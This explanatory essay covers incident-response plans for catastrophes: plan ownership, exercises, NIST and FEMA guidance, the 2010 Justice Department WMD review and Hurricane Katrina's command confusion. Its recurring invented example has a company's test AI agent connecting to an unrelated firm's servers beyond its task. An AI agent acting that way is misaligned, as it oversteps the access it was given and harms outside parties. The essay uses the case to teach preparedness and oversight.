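# Incident-response plans for catastrophic events: ownership, upkeep and exercises

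## What an incident-response plan contains and why catastrophes test it differently

An incident-response plan sets out in writing who does what, with what authority and resources, once someone suspects that a defined kind of incident has begun. Hospitals keep such plans for outbreaks, chemical plants for leaks, governments for terrorist attacks, and many companies for computer break-ins. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need them in case a model causes serious harm or helps someone else cause it.

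In an invented case, a monitoring system at an AI company raises an alarm at 23:40 on a Saturday because a software agent the company is testing has started to connect to an unrelated firm's servers. The engineer on call opens the plan. If it contains a page about the company's commitment to safety, an instruction to escalate to senior leadership as appropriate, and the mobile number of a security director who left in March, she can't tell whether she may stop the test. Stopping it would throw away $300,000 of work, so she spends two hours looking for somebody who knows. If the plan instead lists a duty executive and two deputies with their numbers, and allows the engineer on call to shut the test down on her own judgement and explain afterwards, she stops it by 23:50. Much of the subject is about how an organisation gets those names and that permission into its plan, and how it can find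 out before an emergency whether they work.

### The parts of a plan

American planners have separate guidance for physical emergencies and for computer incidents. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) guide for state and local governments. A base plan on its model has ten parts, from planning assumptions to legal authorities, with annexes for particular hazards such as a pandemic or a radiological release. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-61r3, serves a similar purpose for computer incidents. The two guides use different terms, but someone who has to act on either kind of plan will look for the same few things.

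A reader of the plan will look first for the activation threshold, the condition that puts the plan into effect. Nelson and colleagues distinguish an event, anything observable on a computer system, such as a login, from an incident, which actually or imminently endangers a system or its information, or breaks the law or the organisation's security rules. Someone compares the facts with written criteria and decides whether to declare an incident, and the declaration starts the response. Their guide recommends applying the criteria to "known and assumed" characteristics of the activity, so the person deciding need not wait for proof.

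The plan also assigns roles. The incident commander directs the response during an incident. Before any incident, the plan owner, a person or office, keeps the plan written, current, trained and exercised across the whole organisation. One person can hold both roles, but commanding a response may last a weekend, while owning the plan is desk work that goes on for years. Each role needs deputies, because people sleep, travel and resign. Nelson and colleagues suggest only that an organisation *consider* naming a lead for each incident, which is oddly weak advice.

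People assigned a role in the response need the authority to carry it out. According to Nelson and colleagues, most incident-response policies specify which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and top management may reserve decisions about critical services for itself. If only an executive can approve a shutdown, responders may have to wake one before they can act. An organisation can also authorise outsiders in advance, for instance by letting its cloud provider act automatically against certain attacks.

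Contacts and resources go wrong more easily. The contact list has to include people outside the organisation, including suppliers, regulators and the police, and the plan should identify the staff, equipment and management support it needs. The NIST guide divides communications into four kinds: coordinating among responders, formally notifying those affected, speaking to the public, and sharing information about the threat with others, usually voluntarily. The guide also distinguishes escalation, which adds resources or time, from elevation, which brings in more senior managers. The engineer with the out-of-date phone number needed elevation but could not get it.

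The last part of the plan covers the return to normal. It needs criteria for starting recovery and for declaring it over, and someone has to confirm that the restored systems work and that the original cause is gone.

Planners have to judge how much detail to include. FEMA warns against plans so detailed that staff must follow them to the letter and against plans too general to direct anybody, but it insists that a plan make clear who is responsible for major tasks. Nelson and colleagues accept that nobody can write procedures for every situation, so they advise writing them for the most common incidents and for a few jobs that would be urgent in an emergency, such as rebuilding the system everyone uses to log in.

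Organisations often have other documents that look like an incident-response plan. Prevention plans are meant to lower the chance of an incident, while a response plan takes effect when prevention fails. A continuity plan is for keeping the organisation running, which may conflict with incident response, since the continuity manager wants the service up while the responder wants it off. Nelson and colleagues recommend synchronising the two plans because incidents can undermine business resilience. A general risk policy sets out which risks an organisation will accept and what it promises to do about them. AI developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks from their models, mostly belong in this last group. Even an excellent policy of this kind may lack the contact details an engineer needs during an incident.

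### The cycle of planning, training and exercising

Emergency managers treat the plan as one stage in a repeating cycle. In its exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), FEMA lists the stages as planning, organising and equipping, training, exercising, and evaluating and improving. The programme is still in use. In June, a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), invited public comment on the programme's documentation.

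People easily confuse training with exercises, but an organisation can do a lot of either without doing the other. Training gives staff the knowledge and skills the plan assumes they have. FEMA (2026) reported in May, for example, that more than 270 members of its incident-management teams had taken courses in coordination, decision-making and field leadership over the previous months. An exercise tests the staff and the plan in a simulated incident to find out what fails.

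After an exercise, the evaluators write an after-action report, which describes what went well and what went badly. A real incident should be followed by one too. Each serious fault the report records should lead to a corrective action, which is a change with a named owner, a deadline and a check that it worked. A near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not, can be handled the same way. The plan's owner then revises it, and everyone who trained on the old version has to learn the new one.

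Nothing forces organizations to repeat this loop. In February 2026 FEMA (2026) suspended all work by its national training division that did not directly support that summer's football World Cup. Courses in the host cities went ahead. Fire chiefs elsewhere lost courses, but nothing visibly failed that day, just as nothing visibly fails when a company skips an exercise or leaves a contact list unchanged for a year. Currency, or how well a plan matches today's people, structure, law, resources and threats, declines without anyone deciding to let it. The US Justice Department's plans for an attack with weapons of mass destruction, which its inspector general reviewed in 2010, are a well-documented case.

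### Four kinds of exercise

Exercises differ in how much of the response people actually carry out. All the examples here except the stadium one use the Saturday-night alarm.

| Exercise | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | Staff practise a single task | At 3 a.m. on a Sunday someone rings the duty executive and both deputies, and notes how long each takes to answer |
| Tabletop exercise | Participants talk through their decisions in a simulated incident | Managers, lawyers and engineers spend two hours in a meeting room deciding when to tell the other firm |
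| Functional exercise | Staff carry out coordination and decisions in real time, without deploying in the field | For an afternoon the security, legal and press teams work the case from their own desks and telephone a "regulator" whom a colleague plays; nobody stops a real system |
| Full-scale exercise | People and equipment deploy as they would in a real incident | Fire crews, police and two hospitals respond to a mock chemical release in a stadium, with volunteers made up as casualties |

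A drill would have shown within minutes that the plan still listed the departed director's phone number. A tabletop exercise might well have missed it, since participants tend to say "I would call the director" and move on. A tabletop exercise can, however, bring out a disagreement about who decides. In its doctrine, FEMA asks facilitators to remind participants that the exercise is no-fault, so that they will speak up. In functional and full-scale exercises, controllers follow a prepared schedule of events and feed in injects, which are pieces of new information that force a decision, such as news that the other firm has called a newspaper or that the duty executive is on a plane.

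The doctrine recommends progressing from simpler to harder exercises over several years, though not necessarily in a strictly linear way, and fixing known shortfalls before testing for them. Full-scale exercises are typically the most complex and expensive, so it is wasteful to stage one to find a simple error such as a wrong phone number.

### The Incident Command System and the NIST functions

Fire services in California devised the Incident Command System in the 1970s, after wildfires in which crews from different agencies had struggled to work together. It is a standard organisation chart with one incident commander at the top and sections below for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. The commander opens or closes parts of the chart as the incident grows or shrinks. Where several agencies have legal authority, their commanders can set objectives jointly, an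 arrangement called unified command. The positions are the same everywhere, and people train for a position rather than for a particular employer, so two strangers who have taken the same course can divide the work within minutes of meeting. FEMA's course list of December 2025, for example, has one course for situation unit leaders and another for those who manage resources and demobilisation.

Computer security took up the problem later and approached it differently. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guidance from a first document in 1991 through versions in 2004 and 2012 to the current one, which NIST announced on 3 April 2025 (NIST, 2025). The 2012 version described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. A separate team went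 through the cycle once for each incident. Nelson and colleagues explain that this was realistic when incidents were relatively rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery may take weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until the end to identify lessons does so too late.

The 2025 version replaces the phases with the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Three of them are preparation:

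- Govern, which covers strategy, policy and who is responsible
- Identify, which covers knowing one's systems and risks
- Protect, which covers safeguards

The response consists of Detect, Respond and Recover. The Improvement category, formally part of Identify, collects lessons from all six functions at any time and feeds them back. Nelson and colleagues also rate each element by how directly it supports incident response. Maintaining the plan and learning from exercises rate "high", training for specialised roles "medium", and adequate resources "low". They caution that a low rating means an element is less specific to incidents, not that it is unnecessary, but a finance director could easily misread it.

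NIST has not settled how well this structure suits AI. In slides from May 2026, Nelson lists roles that AI can play in an incident: the target, a deceiver working for either side, or a force multiplier for either side. He then asks which actual incidents would justify new guidance. None of those roles quite describes the Saturday-night alarm, where the company's own agent causes the trouble and no human attacker is involved. NIST's general definition of an incident would still cover it, so the engineer could declare one, but she would find little guidance written for her case.

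### What is different about a catastrophe

The NIST model of constant improvement depends on frequent incidents. A company that deals with a compromised account every week also tests its contact list every week, so it soon finds a wrong number and corrects it. An attack with a weapon of mass destruction, a pandemic or a severe AI incident may not happen once in a plan owner's career, so the plan can be wrong for ten years without anyone noticing. FEMA advises planners to consider how changing conditions may alter the frequency of hazards that a place rarely if ever faces, and what problems would follow. It also points to after-action reports from recent emergencies and exercises as a source of lessons. These are fairly weak substitutes for experience, since the people who design an exercise often share the assumptions of the people who wrote the plan.

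A partial solution is to build the catastrophe plan from procedures that staff already use. Floods, wildfires and chemical spills can all require evacuation and shelter, so FEMA has planners write those tasks once, for every hazard. It argues that experienced staff are most likely to carry out a plan properly if it scales up from familiar work. A company could likewise use one call-out procedure for small and large incidents, which would keep the phone numbers up to date. Steps that only a catastrophe requires, such as switching off a flagship product or phoning a minister, would still be untried.

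Catastrophes also spread across organisations. A chief executive can settle a dispute within a company over whether to shut something down, but there may be nobody who can settle one between a company, a ministry and a foreign victim. Nelson and colleagues observe that organisations helping each other in an incident are usually peers without authority over one another. Their guide recommends including suppliers and other third parties in exercises. For details, it refers readers to *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), which is written for single organisations and does not cover large events with several participants. A company could therefore follow the 2006 guide for years without practising with its regulator.

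Early mistakes can also make an event much harder to handle. An outbreak that doubles every three days is about ten times as large after ten days, so whoever loses those days at the start faces a different problem from the one in the plan. Computer incidents can also grow worse during a delay. Nelson and colleagues point out that the signs of an attack may become more obvious as it proceeds, but the damage may be much greater by then, and that a superficial check of its extent can let it continue indefinitely on systems nobody is watching. They also describe a legitimate reason for delay, leaving an attacker active for a while to gather evidence, but warn that this can be dangerous.

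The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability of a real alarm needed to justify stopping. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss that stopping now would avert if it is, and *c* the cost of stopping. On average, stopping is worth the cost when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. For the engineer, *c* is $300,000. If the worst outcome is a $1 million clean-up, she should stop the test when she thinks the alarm is more than 30% likely to be real. If it is a $1 billion disaster, the threshold falls to 0.03%.

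Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely at midnight, and the formula leaves out the harm done by frequent stops, such as lost evidence and staff who no longer take alarms seriously. Even so, the gap between the two figures is very large. An engineer who stops a test when the probability is near the lower figure will nearly always find that the stop was unnecessary. If her managers hold that against her, she and her colleagues will gradually go back to waiting until they are fairly sure.

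## The US Justice Department's plans for a WMD attack, reviewed in 2010

In 2010 the US Department of Justice had two jobs if terrorists attacked an American city with nerve agent or anthrax. Through the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), it would run the law-enforcement response and the criminal investigation. If the attack overwhelmed state and local police, it would also coordinate help from across the federal government, such as patrols, traffic control and guards for the site. The National Response Framework, the government's general scheme for disasters, assigned the department this second job, which it had delegated to its Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF).

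The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department’s Preparation to Respond to a WMD Incident* (2010) covers both jobs. The office is the department's internal watchdog, and WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction, here meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Its reviewers asked five questions about the department and its agencies:

- Did they have adequate policies and operational plans?
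- Did a person or office manage the work?
- Did they train their staff to respond?
- Did they hold exercises?
- Did they correct the faults that exercises revealed?

The reviewers looked separately at field offices in and around Washington. Between July and December 2009 they held 79 interviews, read orders and plans, analysed the FBI's exercise records and attended a training conference for prosecutors. They assessed only the response at the scene, not prevention, criminal investigation or continuity planning.

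### The FBI and the other agencies

The FBI did well on most of the five questions. It had a WMD directorate, a 24-hour operations centre, and a designated WMD coordinator in each of its 56 field offices. Headquarters units had step-by-step protocols, and agents had checklists and pocket guides. New agents took a basic WMD course at the academy, and the senior agents most likely to direct a federal response received training in the Incident Command System.

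None of the department's other law-enforcement agencies had a plan for a WMD incident. ATF, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the US Marshals Service had staff who handled emergencies in general. The marshals had set up a hazardous-response unit after the September 2001 attacks but disbanded it before 2006. New deputy marshals took one course on recognising and surviving a hazardous release, with no refresher. A senior ATF official told the reviewers that ATF planned to support the FBI rather than respond itself. The DEA and the marshals would draw up plans if the FBI asked for help.

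Baker (2010) accepted the review's conclusions in his Senate testimony for the department, *Government Preparedness and Response to a Terrorist Attack*, but argued that agencies further from the scene would inevitably plan and train differently from the FBI. This argument has some merit, since a drugs agent probably doesn't need advanced training in chemical weapons. But agents supporting the FBI could still have to enter a contaminated area. In one scenario that the reviewers reprint, sarin kills most of the people in an office building, and more die as responders arrive without knowing what is inside.

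The supporting agencies had not agreed with the FBI on what support they would provide, and the FBI's WMD plan for the Washington area gave them no role. Their local officials did not know the plan and had never asked to see it, although the FBI said it would have been willing to share it. The heads of the ATF and DEA offices in Washington believed that the FBI knew what their people could do and would ask when it needed them, but a meeting would have shown whether they were right.

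### Who owned the department's plan

The reviewers interviewed 36 senior officials involved in emergency planning and concluded that nobody managed the department's response as a whole. One official, a deputy assistant attorney general whose job was policy and planning, said it was "not clear" who was responsible for WMD response. A special assistant to the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-in-command, attended meetings with other departments. Officials in the National Security Division and in the office that supports federal prosecutors dealt mainly with legal questions, and the FBI managed its own activities.

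The department once had something close to a plan owner. A lawyer on loan to the Deputy Attorney General's office from 2002 to 2006 told the reviewers that he had coordinated response planning across the department and briefed the Deputy Attorney General regularly. When his assignment ended, the department cut the position and divided the work among several people.

A 1988 Justice Department order created a Crisis Management Committee, whose members included the Attorney General and the director of the FBI, to guide planning and oversee periodic exercises. In 1996 the Attorney General added a group of lawyers to coordinate legal support in a crisis. The documents establishing them were still in force in 2009, but neither the committee nor the group existed.

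The department had noticed the problem itself, and in January 2006 its head of administration proposed a new order to replace the one from 1988. Within weeks the counterterrorism lawyers sent back a critique asking for more offices on the committee, but they agreed that the department was "long overdue" for a proper structure. No one on record opposed the idea. In May 2010 the order was still a draft that a lawyer had yet to review.

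In August 2009, while the review was under way, the Deputy Attorney General told four offices to appoint a senior coordinator each. The reviewers thought this might prolong the fragmentation, because each coordinator would answer to their own office and none would direct the others. The National Security Division's crisis coordinator had told them that "you need clout" and that nobody listens to an official below the Deputy Attorney General's level. His own job was to get prosecutors' emergency planning back on track, but he had spent much of his time on other duties, including a criminal investigation.

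### A plan from 1996 and a draft from 2008

The Attorney General approved the department's Critical Incident Response Plan in May 1996, and nobody had updated it since. It did not deal with WMD. In the meantime, the government had created the Department of Homeland Security, given the FBI new counterterrorism duties and adopted a standard method for managing incidents. A 2003 presidential directive required federal agencies to adopt that method by the start of fiscal 2005, so the department's plan did not comply with national policy.

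Some of the 1996 plan was still sound, such as the instruction for the DEA and the marshals to coordinate with the FBI in a crisis. But it did not cover ATF's public-safety job, which dated from 2006.

ATF had written a newer plan for that job in January 2008, but the department had still not approved it by March 2010. ATF replied that the 13 agencies concerned had approved it several times and that future versions would no longer carry the word "draft". Most of what the plan called for was missing. Until April 2010, four administrative staff worked on the job alongside their other duties. ATF then raised the number of positions to 13 and filled seven of them. It had no list of the officers and equipment that other agencies could send, because those agencies had not fully answered its requests and it had no staff to follow up. It also had not settled how officers from other agencies would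 become deputy marshals, without which they might not know whether they had legal authority to act. These gaps were partly due to a lack of money. ATF had asked for funds for fiscal 2008, but the department did not include them in its budget request until fiscal 2011.

ATF's public-safety staff told the reviewers that they were "totally unprepared" for a WMD incident and that "everybody would be winging it". The Los Angeles Times applied the first phrase to the whole department in its headline, *Justice Department ‘totally unprepared’ for WMD attack, report finds* (2010). The staff were describing one of the department's two jobs, and the reviewers described the department more mildly, as "not fully prepared".

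Few people outside ATF seem to have known that it led the department's public-safety role. Of the 12 field managers the reviewers questioned in the Washington area, six knew that the department had this role, and only three of those knew that ATF led it. The other six (four marshals, one DEA official and one FBI official) knew neither. The sample was small, and requests for help would normally come from headquarters anyway. But Washington is an obvious target, and if awareness was this poor there, it was probably no better in most other cities.

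### 936 exercises and 25 reports

FBI field offices took part in at least 936 WMD exercises from fiscal 2005 to fiscal 2009, between 168 and 215 a year. The number was probably higher, since only 45 of the 56 offices sent data. Slightly more than half were field exercises, and the rest were tabletop exercises or simulations run from a command post. Local police forces sponsored 653 of the exercises, while the FBI sponsored 46 on its own and one jointly with the Department of Energy.

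The other Justice agencies were absent from most of the exercises. FBI records show that at least one of them attended 22 exercises and none attended 591, but don't show who attended the other 323. Two national exercises in the period tested the response to a WMD attack. ATF joined both, but in the 2007 exercise it practised supporting the FBI, and it had never tested its public-safety role in a national exercise.

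The DEA objected to the finding that it had not taken part in WMD exercises. It pointed to national exercises between 2005 and 2008 in which its leaders had moved to emergency sites during a simulated attack. The Inspector General's office answered that those exercises tested the DEA's continuity plan, not its response to an attack. The DEA's emergency managers had told the reviewers that they had never joined an exercise simulating the scene of an attack. The reviewers' argument was stronger, but a DEA manager who counted every exercise with a WMD scenario would have thought the agency well practised.

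The FBI held many exercises but kept poor records of what it learned from them. According to its own data, 473 of the 936 exercises had a written after-action report, 335 had none, and the status of the other 128 was unknown. When the reviewers asked for the reports, they received 25, of which the FBI had written 13. Some offices had sent no after-action material, and the FBI had no central file, so many of the missing reports may have existed but would not have helped an agent planning the next exercise in another city.

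The reviewers asked nine FBI officials whether the rules required a report. Four said yes. The five who said no explained that the host agency usually wrote it, which is plausible because the FBI was seldom the host. But a local police force that hosts writes about its own faults, and may not record that the FBI's coordinator arrived late or lacked the right equipment. The review therefore doesn't really answer its fifth question, about correcting faults, and it gives no figure for faults corrected at the FBI or anywhere else.

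### The department's reply and the months after it

The department replied in May 2010 that it agreed with the main conclusion and all five recommendations, but the Inspector General's office was satisfied with its reply to only two of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the department promised | Inspector General's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Give one person or office authority to manage WMD response across the department | To name an official in the Deputy Attorney General's office | Satisfactory |
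| Bring the department's policies and plan into line with national ones | A new committee to review them | Satisfactory |
| Make each agency update its own plans and coordinate with the others | Nothing specific | Incomplete |
| Oversee the agencies so that they maintain plans, train, exercise and correct faults | Oversight of training | Incomplete: nothing on plans, exercises or corrections |
| Prepare for the public-safety job, which includes reconsidering ATF's lead, approving its plan and filling posts | More funding; it also cited three successful tests by ATF | Incomplete: none of the tests involved WMD |

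All five recommendations stayed open until the department could show that it had acted. Its firm promises were for one-time steps, such as naming an official or setting up a committee, and it was vaguest about work it would have to repeat every year.

The department moved quickly at first. In *The OIG Report on the Department of Justice's Readiness to Respond*, his Senate testimony as Inspector General that August, Fine (2010) reported that an associate deputy attorney general now coordinated emergency-response policy. A new Emergency Preparedness Committee was meeting every two weeks. Baker, who chaired it, told the same hearing that the committee had to finish its review by 10 October. One of its working groups was already testing the department's existing plans against imagined WMD attacks around Washington, and another was considering whether ATF should keep the public-safety job. A permanent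 office under a senior director was only something the department "should consider". The Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2010), covering the months to the end of September, records the new coordinator and the committee but no permanent office.

In February 2011 The Washington Times (2011) reported that Cynthia Schnedar, the acting Inspector General, had called the department's WMD plans "uncoordinated and fragmented" in testimony to a House subcommittee. She also said the department had not made anyone responsible for central oversight. This is hard to reconcile with Fine's account from six months earlier, but Schnedar may have been repeating the findings of May 2010, which her words closely match. Neither her reported testimony nor the documents from 2010 mention any of the five recommendations being closed, so it is unclear how much of the summer's work lasted.

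### What happened to earlier fixes

The department had a similar experience earlier with its prosecutors' response plans. In 1996 the Attorney General told each of the 93 US Attorneys, who run the federal prosecutors' offices, to have their office appoint a crisis coordinator and write a plan. The Inspector General's *Review of the Critical Incident Response Plans* (2003) compared these plans with a list of 48 basic actions that the department had drawn up in 1999, based partly on its own past mistakes. For instance, the list included overlapping shifts because of a finding about fatigue from the deadly 1992 siege at Ruby Ridge, Idaho.

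Of 76 plans on file, 12 covered at least half of the 48 actions and four covered them all. Eleven offices had only added their name to a five-page sample, and one had sent in its building's evacuation plan. More than 60% of the 81 coordinators who answered a survey said their office had held no exercise since 1996. The department had nevertheless announced in its performance report for 2001 that it had met its target, because 88 offices had said by e-mail that their plans were complete, and it then dropped the target.

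The offices responsible disputed some of these conclusions but, according to the Inspector General's office, agreed with nine of the ten recommendations. According to its *Follow-up Review of the Critical Incident Response Plans* (2007), a panel of experienced coordinators then wrote a model plan, all 93 offices revised theirs, and the panel rejected only seven of the revised plans. In 2004, 78 offices held an exercise.

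In 2005, only 39 offices held an exercise. The Gulf Coast hurricanes explain very little of the fall, since they struck five of the 54 offices that held none. By November 2006, 45 offices had held an exercise for that year. Only 16 had held one in each of the three years, as the model plan required. Offices nearly always wrote an after-action report on their first exercise, but of the 53 that held more than one, fewer than half wrote up any of the later ones.

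The 2007 review gives several reasons. One employee had been tracking the exercises but stopped in June 2005, shortly before changing jobs. That October, an official removed the questions about crisis plans from the checklist for periodic inspections of prosecutors' offices, to "streamline" it. The department had created the position of national coordinator, but then assigned him its avian flu preparations as well. Local coordinators were leaving the role at a rate of 23% a year, compared with 6% for federal prosecutors generally, and 16 new ones had received no training. Some offices with a vacancy appointed a coordinator only when they needed someone to fill in the reviewers' survey. The coordinators were also full-time prosecutors, and they pointed out that their bosses judged them on prosecutions.

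The written plans were better than the exercises. By 2010 the prosecutors' template reflected the national framework, though the department's own plan still did not. However, reviewers that year found that the offices for Washington and eastern Virginia had both left the template's WMD guidance out of their plans.

### Preparation and performance

The 2010 reviewers judged the department from documents, training records and interviews, since they had no attack to judge it by. Such evidence can show that an organisation lacks a plan, but it is weaker evidence of how its people would behave in an attack.

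The FBI might have been less prepared than its favourable 2010 review suggests. In September 2009 the same watchdog had published an audit, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Weapons of Mass Destruction Coordinator Program*, about the coordinators on whom each field office relied. Fine reminded the Senate that many of them could not name the main WMD threats facing their area, and that the FBI had never set out what qualifications the job required. The 2010 review mentions this in a footnote. It judged the FBI favourably because the FBI had plans, courses and exercises, but an agency can have all of these while the people in key posts still don't know enough.

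The other agencies might have done better than expected. Around Washington, they constantly planned inaugurations and state visits together and knew one another's staff. ATF counted at least ten real emergencies since 2006 in which its public-safety work had played a crucial part. However, all ten were storms, floods or a wildfire, and an inauguration, unlike a WMD attack, begins with roles assigned and equipment in place.

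The best evidence about performance comes from the prosecutors. Hurricanes Ivan, Katrina and Rita forced seven prosecutors' offices to use their new plans in 2004 and 2005, and six of the seven had held an exercise beforehand. Coordinators told the 2007 reviewers that the exercises had helped managers make decisions in time and had introduced them to the people they would be working with. All seven offices held another exercise the following year, while most offices that had not been hit by a storm were letting their exercises lapse. The accounts of performance are self-reported, with no comparison group. The offices also had days of warning before the storms, which they might not have before a WMD attack.

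## How ownership of a plan works and fails

A plan owner spends most of her time getting work from people, most of whom work for someone else and have more pressing things to do. At the AI company with the Saturday-night alarm, she would get the security, research, legal and press teams each to write their part of the plan. Reading the parts together, she might notice that two teams both expect to phone the regulator, and she would have their managers decide which one should. She would check the contact list every month, arrange courses and exercises, and follow up on each fault an exercise revealed until somebody fixed it. After 2006 the US Justice Department had nobody doing this job for its WMD plans.

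### What a plan owner needs

A plan's owner needs enough authority to make every unit in the plan finish its part. Federal planners lacked this authority in 2004, according to *Failures in National Response Plan*, a chapter of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was then finishing the National Response Plan, the forerunner of the National Response Framework. A supplement for catastrophes listed, hour by hour, what each agency would send without waiting for a request.

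David Garratt, the FEMA official who chaired the group writing the supplement, said it was 99% complete by late 2004. Every agency approved it except the Defense Department, which had concerns about a separate agreement on paying for certain medical care. The parties signed that agreement around 6 September 2005, eight days after Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast, and apparently only after White House staff stepped in. The supplement might have got supplies moving sooner, though the investigators doubted it would have been enough.

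The chairman of a working group can't overrule the Pentagon, so he has to reach somebody who can. A plan's owner needs access to the top executive for the same reason. A dispute between the lawyers and the security team can sit for a year if she has to pass it up through three managers, but it may take ten minutes to settle if she sees the chief executive every month.

A plan's owner also needs staff and a budget. DHS chose a centre to teach the new plan to federal, state and local officials, but the centre had another main task and had filled seven of its ten authorised posts. It relied largely on online sessions, some as short as 15 minutes. By 2004, FEMA's emergency response teams no longer had money to train and exercise. Bill Carwile, who led the federal response to Katrina in Mississippi, told Senate investigators that FEMA had reported the teams as ready when he didn't feel they were.

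To require exercises, the plan's owner needs the authority to take senior people away from their work for a day. A written rule isn't enough, since most federal prosecutors' offices had one and still skipped exercises. The owner also needs a named deputy who already knows the plan, so that it doesn't start to go out of date when she resigns.

### Owners, commanders and coordinators

An owner who also commands a long response has no time for the plan. The National Response Plan barred the official leading a federal response from holding any other job that might distract from it. After Katrina, DHS nevertheless gave that role to Michael Brown, who remained head of FEMA. His superiors argued that the two jobs complemented each other. The Senate committee disagreed, pointing out that a small earthquake struck California three days after Katrina's landfall and Hurricane Rita was threatening the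 coast within four weeks. Someone had to prepare for these events while the Katrina response continued.

A coordinator who can only convene meetings has less authority than an owner. If the press team doesn't send its chapter, the coordinator can ask again and record in the minutes that it is late, but an owner can have the chief executive tell the head of press to deliver it by Friday. Job titles are a poor guide to which role someone has, so it is better to ask what happens when a unit refuses.

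Some organisations never assign ownership of a plan. The Senate investigators concluded that, after a first round of training at headquarters, apparently no one at DHS was responsible for ensuring that the National Response Plan was properly implemented. Other organisations divide ownership among several people or agencies, each of whom can truthfully say that their own part is finished. The 2005 plan made DHS and the Justice Department jointly responsible for public safety without specifying how they should share the responsibility, and the two departments didn't settle the question before the storm. The committee partly blamed this for the late arrival of federal law enforcement.

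A vacant post is harder to notice, because the organisation chart still lists it and colleagues assume someone is doing the work. A role can also disappear when its holder leaves, as the Justice Department's did. This tends to happen when the duties belong to a capable person rather than to a post, so nobody thinks to advertise for a successor.

### A chain of four phone calls

At a hypothetical AI company, the engineer on call may stop a model only after reaching four people in turn: the heads of security and research, the chief lawyer and the chief executive. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable within 15 minutes. If each person's availability is independent of the others', the probability that she reaches all four is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so she would fail to reach at least one of them about one time in three.

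Suppose each of the four has a deputy who is just as easy to reach, and the engineer rings both at once. A link then fails only if neither person answers, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chain succeeds with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, though it can still take an hour.

Assuming independence is too optimistic, because all eight people may use the same phone network or be on the same flight to a company retreat. Suppose an outage makes everybody unreachable in one emergency in 20, on top of the ordinary chance that any one person doesn't pick up.

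| Arrangement | Chance of success if independent | Chance with a shared outage in 5% of emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Four people, no deputies | 66% | 62% |
| Four people, one deputy each | 96% | 91% |
| Four people, two deputies each | 99.6% | 95% |
| Two people, one deputy each | 98% | 93% |

If all the deputies depend on the same network, and that network has a 5% chance of being down, the company can't have more than a 95% chance of reaching one of them, however many it appoints. A second means of contact would help more than a third deputy. The real chance of an outage is probably higher than 5%, because the emergency itself can cause one. Louisiana's emergency centre coordinated with its parishes by conference call until Katrina cut off the calls on the morning of 29 August, and it didn't hold another until 9 September. At an AI company, responders might have to switch off the internal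 messaging system themselves if they suspected that an intruder was reading it.

The table also shows that a chain of two people, each with a deputy, is better than a chain of four. If the engineer may stop the model on her own judgement, the stop doesn't depend on reaching anyone by phone. Four executives are unlikely to give up their veto at an engineer's request, so the plan owner has to get her that permission in advance.

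### Two people in charge after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,500 people. It was the first major test of the National Response Plan, which DHS had published less than eight months earlier. The plan was more than 400 pages long and placed two federal officials at the head of the response.

The Federal Coordinating Officer, a post created by statute, had traditionally led the federal response on the ground. The Principal Federal Official was a new post. The plan called its holder "the lead federal official" but gave him no authority to direct the coordinating officer or anybody else's staff. Only the coordinating officer could commit federal money, according to *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House select committee's report on the response. Bruce Baughman, who ran Alabama's emergency agency, told the Senate that in Louisiana "we had two people in charge".

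Participants had already been confused about these same two posts in April 2005, during TOPOFF 3, a very large DHS exercise with simulated attacks in New Jersey and Connecticut. The department's quick review in May noted confusion over roles at every level of government. The Senate investigators found that little seemed to have been done about it by the time of the storm in August.

Jeff Smith, Louisiana's senior official in the joint response, counted three federal commands. William Lokey, the coordinating officer, worked beside him in Baton Rouge. Vice Admiral Thad Allen, who replaced Brown as Principal Federal Official, directed operations from New Orleans. Lieutenant General Russel Honoré ran the active-duty military force from a ship and took requests directly from local officials. The Select Committee found "ample evidence" for Smith's view, and Lokey and his deputy largely agreed with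 him, though Smith had a motive to blame Washington because FEMA officials were calling his state dysfunctional.

The confusion delayed the evacuation of the Superdome, the New Orleans stadium where thousands had taken shelter. National Guard officers there said the police were in charge, while the senior police officer said the Guard was. On the night after landfall, a FEMA official, Phil Parr, worked with a Guard officer on a plan to empty the stadium by helicopter. They had the plan ready by Wednesday morning and expected the evacuation to take 30 hours. The governor had told the head of the state's National Guard to ask Honoré for help. The Guard commander did so without telling FEMA, then ordered his officers at the stadium to stop planning because Honoré would take over. Parr estimated that this delayed the evacuation by 24 hours.

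About three weeks after Allen's appointment, the government also made him coordinating officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama. This ended the dispute over who was in charge, but it meant that Allen replaced Carwile in Mississippi, where the response was working fairly well. Carwile complained that Allen had ignored Mississippi until then.

Mississippi, like Louisiana, had two or three days of chaos. But its state and local responders had trained extensively in the Incident Command System, and Carwile and the state's emergency director had worked side by side since before landfall. Two days after the storm, Louisiana brought in a consultant to teach the system. The comparison isn't quite fair, because New Orleans was flooded and southeastern Louisiana remained dangerous for longer. Still, the same federal plan, with the same muddled pair of posts, worked better where people had prepared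 together.

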